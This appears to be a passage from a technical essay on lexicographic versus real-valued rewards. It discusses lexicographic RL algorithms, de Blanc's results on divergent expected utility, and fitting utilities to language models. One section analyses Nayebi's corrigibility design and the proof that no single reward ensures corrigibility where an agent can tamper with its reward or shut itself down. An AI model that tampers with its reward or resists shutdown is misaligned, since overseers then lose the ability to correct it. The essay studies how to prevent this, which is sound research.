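If expressing a task means ranking every lottery correctly, no real-valued reward can express the task of an agent that gives safety absolute priority. Defenders of the reward hypothesis can accept this but deny that such a task is a rational goal, since it violates continuity. That reply depends on the case for continuity, which is weaker than the case for independence.

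In practice, a real-valued reward can often still produce the right behaviour. A finite environment has finitely many policies that choose a fixed action in each state, so if both rewards are discounted in the same way, the earlier approximation for finitely many choices applies. A small enough weight on the second reward then preserves the priority of survival. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

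But a designer who doesn't know the environment can't choose the weight in advance, because another environment may contain policies whose survival probabilities are closer together. The argument from the Archimedean axiom is therefore a good objection to specifying a goal with one number before knowing where the agent will act, but a poor reason to expect reinforcement learning to fail, since designers can give the agent two numbers.

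### Learning one reward and then another

Designers had algorithms for this before the 2025 theorems. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of them. The simplest version keeps a table for each reward, in which the entry Qᵢ(s, a) estimates the future total of reward i if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent chooses an action as follows:

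1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it picks an action at random, in order to explore.
2. Otherwise, it finds the highest Q₁ and keeps every action whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of it.
3. Among the remaining actions, it finds the highest Q₂ and keeps every action within τ of that, and so on through the list of rewards.
4. It picks at random from the actions that are left.

After seeing the result, the agent moves each Qᵢ(s, a) part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action among those that pass the filters for all higher-priority rewards. Updates to the second table therefore never use the value of a next action that the first reward rules out.

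The tolerance is there because two estimates of equal values rarely match exactly. Without it, errors in Q₁ would settle nearly every choice, and the second reward would hardly ever matter. This is a practical form of the problem that a program can't confirm ties between real numbers.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under standard conditions on learning, if τ is positive and smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. As written, this condition rules out exact ties, so the second reward would never affect the choice. Presumably they mean the smallest non-zero gap. They call the condition quite strong, since the gap generally can't be known in advance.

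For a larger tolerance τ, the agent provably ends up falling short of the best possible total for the first reward by at most about τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as much as 1, because the agent may give up 0.01 at every step. There is a similar guarantee for the second reward, measured against its total under a lexicographically optimal policy, but none for the third.

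#### What the tolerance does to the ordering

If τ is larger than some of the gaps, the agent may have no preference ordering. With a tolerance of one in a million, it has the same circular preferences as before over A (no risk, no money), B (a risk of 0.6 in a million, for $1) and C (1.2 in a million, for $2). Adding A also changes its choice between B and C, even though it doesn't choose A. Given only B and C, it picks C. Given all three, it discards C as too risky compared with A and picks B for the dollar. No utility function, real-valued or lexicographic, produces choices like these.

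Skalse and colleagues mention in an appendix that one could implement the tolerance by rounding the values to low precision. This works differently if the agent compares the rounded values directly. If it rounds the first value to the nearest whole number and uses the second to break ties, its preferences are transitive. They also have an order representation, which we get by adding the rounded first value to a version of the second compressed to lie between 0 and 1. But they have no linear representation. First values of 0.96 and 0.04 round to 1 and 0, but after an even mixture with a lottery whose first value is 0, they become 0.48 and 0.02. Both round to 0, so the second value breaks the tie and may reverse the preference.

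#### Changing weights and test results

Another family of algorithms in the paper adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms first improve the policy on reward 1, then on reward 2 while requiring reward 1 to stay within a small tolerance of the level it reached. A penalty weight enforces this requirement, rising while reward 1 is too low and falling otherwise. Each update therefore follows an ordinary weighted sum of the two objectives, but the weights change during training, so they in effect search for the weight that a designer couldn't have chosen in advance.

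Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three algorithms for constrained problems, running each ten times in each of three simulated tasks. In one task, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. A neural-network version of the table method was the safest but earned no reward. This result fits the objection that a lexicographic agent hardly ever gets to its second criterion, since random moves make many routes slightly risky. However, the two policy-adjusting versions were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms and earned more reward than either.

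In another task, the agent drove a car through a busy junction. No algorithm had noticeably fewer collisions than a driver acting at random, but the lexicographic ones learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues consider this a graceful failure, though a designer who cared about safety above all might prefer the car to stay still.

### Safety priorities made from ordinary weights

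An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The paper describes the combination as lexicographic. Its formula, however, is a weighted sum,

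U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with real weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅. Every objective has limits on its size, so U is a bounded utility and the agent simply maximises its expected value. It satisfies independence and continuity, and it has an expected-utility representation.

Nayebi secures the priorities by requiring large enough gaps between the weights. Let B be the largest size of the task utility, and let c be a minimum size for the penalty on irreversible effects. The conditions are

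- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

If B = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, the weights 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three. Lying changes the third objective from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 44. The agent could gain at most 21 + 2 = 23 from the fourth and fifth objectives together, so it won't lie for their sake.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of truth and task utility will sometimes risk saying something false. Suppose it is 99% sure of a statement, and making it would raise the expected task utility by 0.5. The 1% chance of saying something false lowers the expected sum by only 0.44, so the agent makes the statement. An agent that gave truth lexicographic priority would keep silent. A larger weight on truth would lower the acceptable risk but never to zero, because with a bounded real utility some small enough risk is always acceptable for a fixed gain.

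A designer may want this, because an assistant that refused to make any statement with a tiny chance of being false would say very little. But the guarantee then depends on the actual weights and the risks the agent faces, and calling the sum lexicographic makes that easy to miss.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and have learned the objectives imperfectly. The extension requires safety margins larger than anything the agent could gain later. The smallest margin, which is less than α₄, must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount per step and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Since α₄ is smaller than each of the first three weights, M is more than 4α₄. So α₄ must be greater than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is less than 1/9. Increasing the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because it also increases M. The theorem therefore covers only agents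 that value a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one, which is too steep a discount for most long tasks.

The paper also proves that no single reward of the usual kind makes an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain class, where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward. Nayebi's own agent still adds its objectives into one real number at every step, so any improvement must come from what the objectives measure, and the proof doesn't show that corrigibility needs more than real numbers. Nayebi suggests measures for current language models, such as the probability that the model stops when told to, but the paper supports the design with proofs, not experiments.

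### Agents that consider every computable hypothesis

Infinite lotteries can cause problems even for designers who accept a real-valued utility. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, chooses actions by weighing all computable hypotheses about its environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. There are infinitely many hypotheses, so every action is an infinite lottery.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a general utility function over histories, finite or infinite. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, it requires this function to be continuous, meaning that histories that share a long enough beginning have nearly the same utility. This is a condition on outcomes, unlike the continuity axioms, which concern probabilities.

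The paper gives an example of a discontinuous utility with no optimal policy. The agent should take a certain action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. For instance, the utility could be 1 − 1/2ⁿ if the agent first takes the action at step n, and 0 if it never does. This utility is bounded, so every lottery has an expected utility, and the agent's preferences have a representation in all three senses even though no policy is best.

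If only finitely many things can happen at each step, a continuous utility function must also be bounded. Suppose it were unbounded. Then there would be a first step such that utility is unbounded over the histories that begin with it, a second step such that utility is unbounded over the histories that begin with those two steps, and so on. Together, these steps form an infinite history. Utility would be unbounded over the histories that share any given number of its first steps, so the function would not be continuous at that history.

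#### Why expected utility diverges

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations so far. The probabilities need not be computable, but they must stay above some positive computable function. If the absolute value of the utility stays above an unbounded computable function, the expected utility of every action is undefined. A computable utility therefore has convergent expectations exactly when it is bounded.

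A prior in the style of Ray Solomonoff gives a probability of about 1/2ⁿ to a hypothesis that needs a program of n bits. For each whole number k, one such hypothesis is that the environment will fit all past observations and then, whatever the agent does, produce the first output on some fixed list with a utility of at least 10ᵏ. If the utility is computable and has no upper limit, a program can find this output by working through the list.

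The programs for different values of k differ only in k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits to write in a form that marks its own end. The probability of the hypothesis is therefore at least about C/k² for some constant C, and its contribution to expected utility is at least about C × 10ᵏ/k². Even if C is one in a trillion, the contribution is already 250,000 for k = 20, and it keeps growing with k, so the sum can't converge. Every action becomes a St. Petersburg lottery, and the agent can't use expected utility to prefer one to another.

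De Blanc's result shows that an agent can't give enormous prizes correspondingly small probabilities if its prior favours short descriptions and its utility function is computable and unbounded. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so the probabilities can't fall as fast as the prizes grow. In the discussion of Christiano's impossibility results, one respondent hoped that sound reasoning would make them fall that fast, which the result rules out for such agents.

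#### Four remedies

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the problem to choices between policies and discusses four ways out. The utility could depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply, and whether expected utility converges would depend on the utility chosen.

The utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. This utility has no upper limit, but de Blanc states that its expected value is finite for every policy. No program can calculate the utility, so an agent could at best approximate it.

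The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. This is the same strategy as keeping unbounded utility and admitting only lotteries with finite expected absolute utility, and it has the same weakness, since the agent may be wrong to exclude a hypothesis.

De Blanc's last and, in his view, perhaps simplest suggestion is to bound the utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges. Countable independence also implies that utility is bounded. This agreement strengthens the case for bounded utility because de Blanc's argument does not rely on intuitions about infinite mixtures. It assumes only that an agent gives every computable hypothesis some probability and has to choose.

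### Utilities measured in language models

A language model has no stated utility function, so researchers ask it to choose between options and try to fit one to its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues test whether a consistent utility function fits models' stated preferences across diverse scenarios, and conclude that more capable models form increasingly coherent values. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) adopts their method and reports their main finding as closer agreement between observed choices and fitted utilities in larger models.

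The method uses a Thurstonian model, which allows for inconsistent answers. Each option has an average utility μ and a spread σ. For every comparison, the model imagines a random draw from a bell curve for each option, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, for example, A wins about 76% of the time.

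If a utility model fits a language model's choices well, that is evidence that the language model's preferences order the options in the survey. The fit would be bad if the language model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time, because any three average utilities predict a probability of 50% or less for at least one of those choices. But a real-valued utility can represent any complete and transitive ordering of finitely many options, so a good fit can't distinguish between theories of preference that differ only over infinitely many lotteries.

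*Utility Engineering* also examines whether the fitted utilities have the expected-utility property. A researcher can test this by including lotteries among the options. If two outcomes have fitted utilities of 0 and 2, a coin toss between them should have a fitted utility of 1. A clear failure would be evidence against a linear representation, and so against independence or continuity. Success would support a linear representation for the lotteries in the survey and similar ones.

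A language model's preferences over infinite lotteries are harder to test, although a prompt can describe such a lottery in a sentence. A model that ranked the St. Petersburg lottery above each of its prizes would violate countable independence. But a researcher could ask about only finitely many of the prizes, and a model whose utility function has a high upper bound might also rank the lottery above all of those.

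#### Why the data can't reveal a lexicographic agent

No finite series of refusals to risk death for a dollar can establish that an agent gives survival absolute priority. If an extra dollar adds 1 unit of utility and life has W more units than death, refusing a one-in-a-million risk shows only that W is greater than 999,999. Refusing a one-in-a-billion risk raises that lower bound to 999,999,999. However, one deliberate acceptance of a positive risk would refute the claim that the agent gives survival absolute priority.

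Random variation in the answers makes the test weaker still. Suppose a language model picks A over B in all of 100 trials. In the Thurstonian model, the probability of this result is Φ(d)¹⁰⁰, where d is the difference between the options' average utilities, divided by their combined spread. This probability rises towards 1 as d increases, so the results put no upper limit on d. They only make small values unlikely, since the chance of 100 identical answers would be under 5% if d were less than about 1.9. If a fitting program reports a finite utility difference in such a case, the figure is finite only because of the program's settings, such as a penalty on large values, and a researcher shouldn't treat it as a measured exchange rate.

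A researcher can sometimes read an artificial agent's decision procedure, whereas a person's choices may be the only evidence of their preferences. The code for Skalse and colleagues' table method filters actions by one reward and then the next. Nayebi's agent would look lexicographic in any survey that offered it only definite violations of its safety objectives, but the weights on its objectives show that it would accept a small enough risk of a violation. A trained language model has no such list of weights, so for now researchers have to infer its priorities from its answers, including answers about risks much smaller than those in an ordinary survey.
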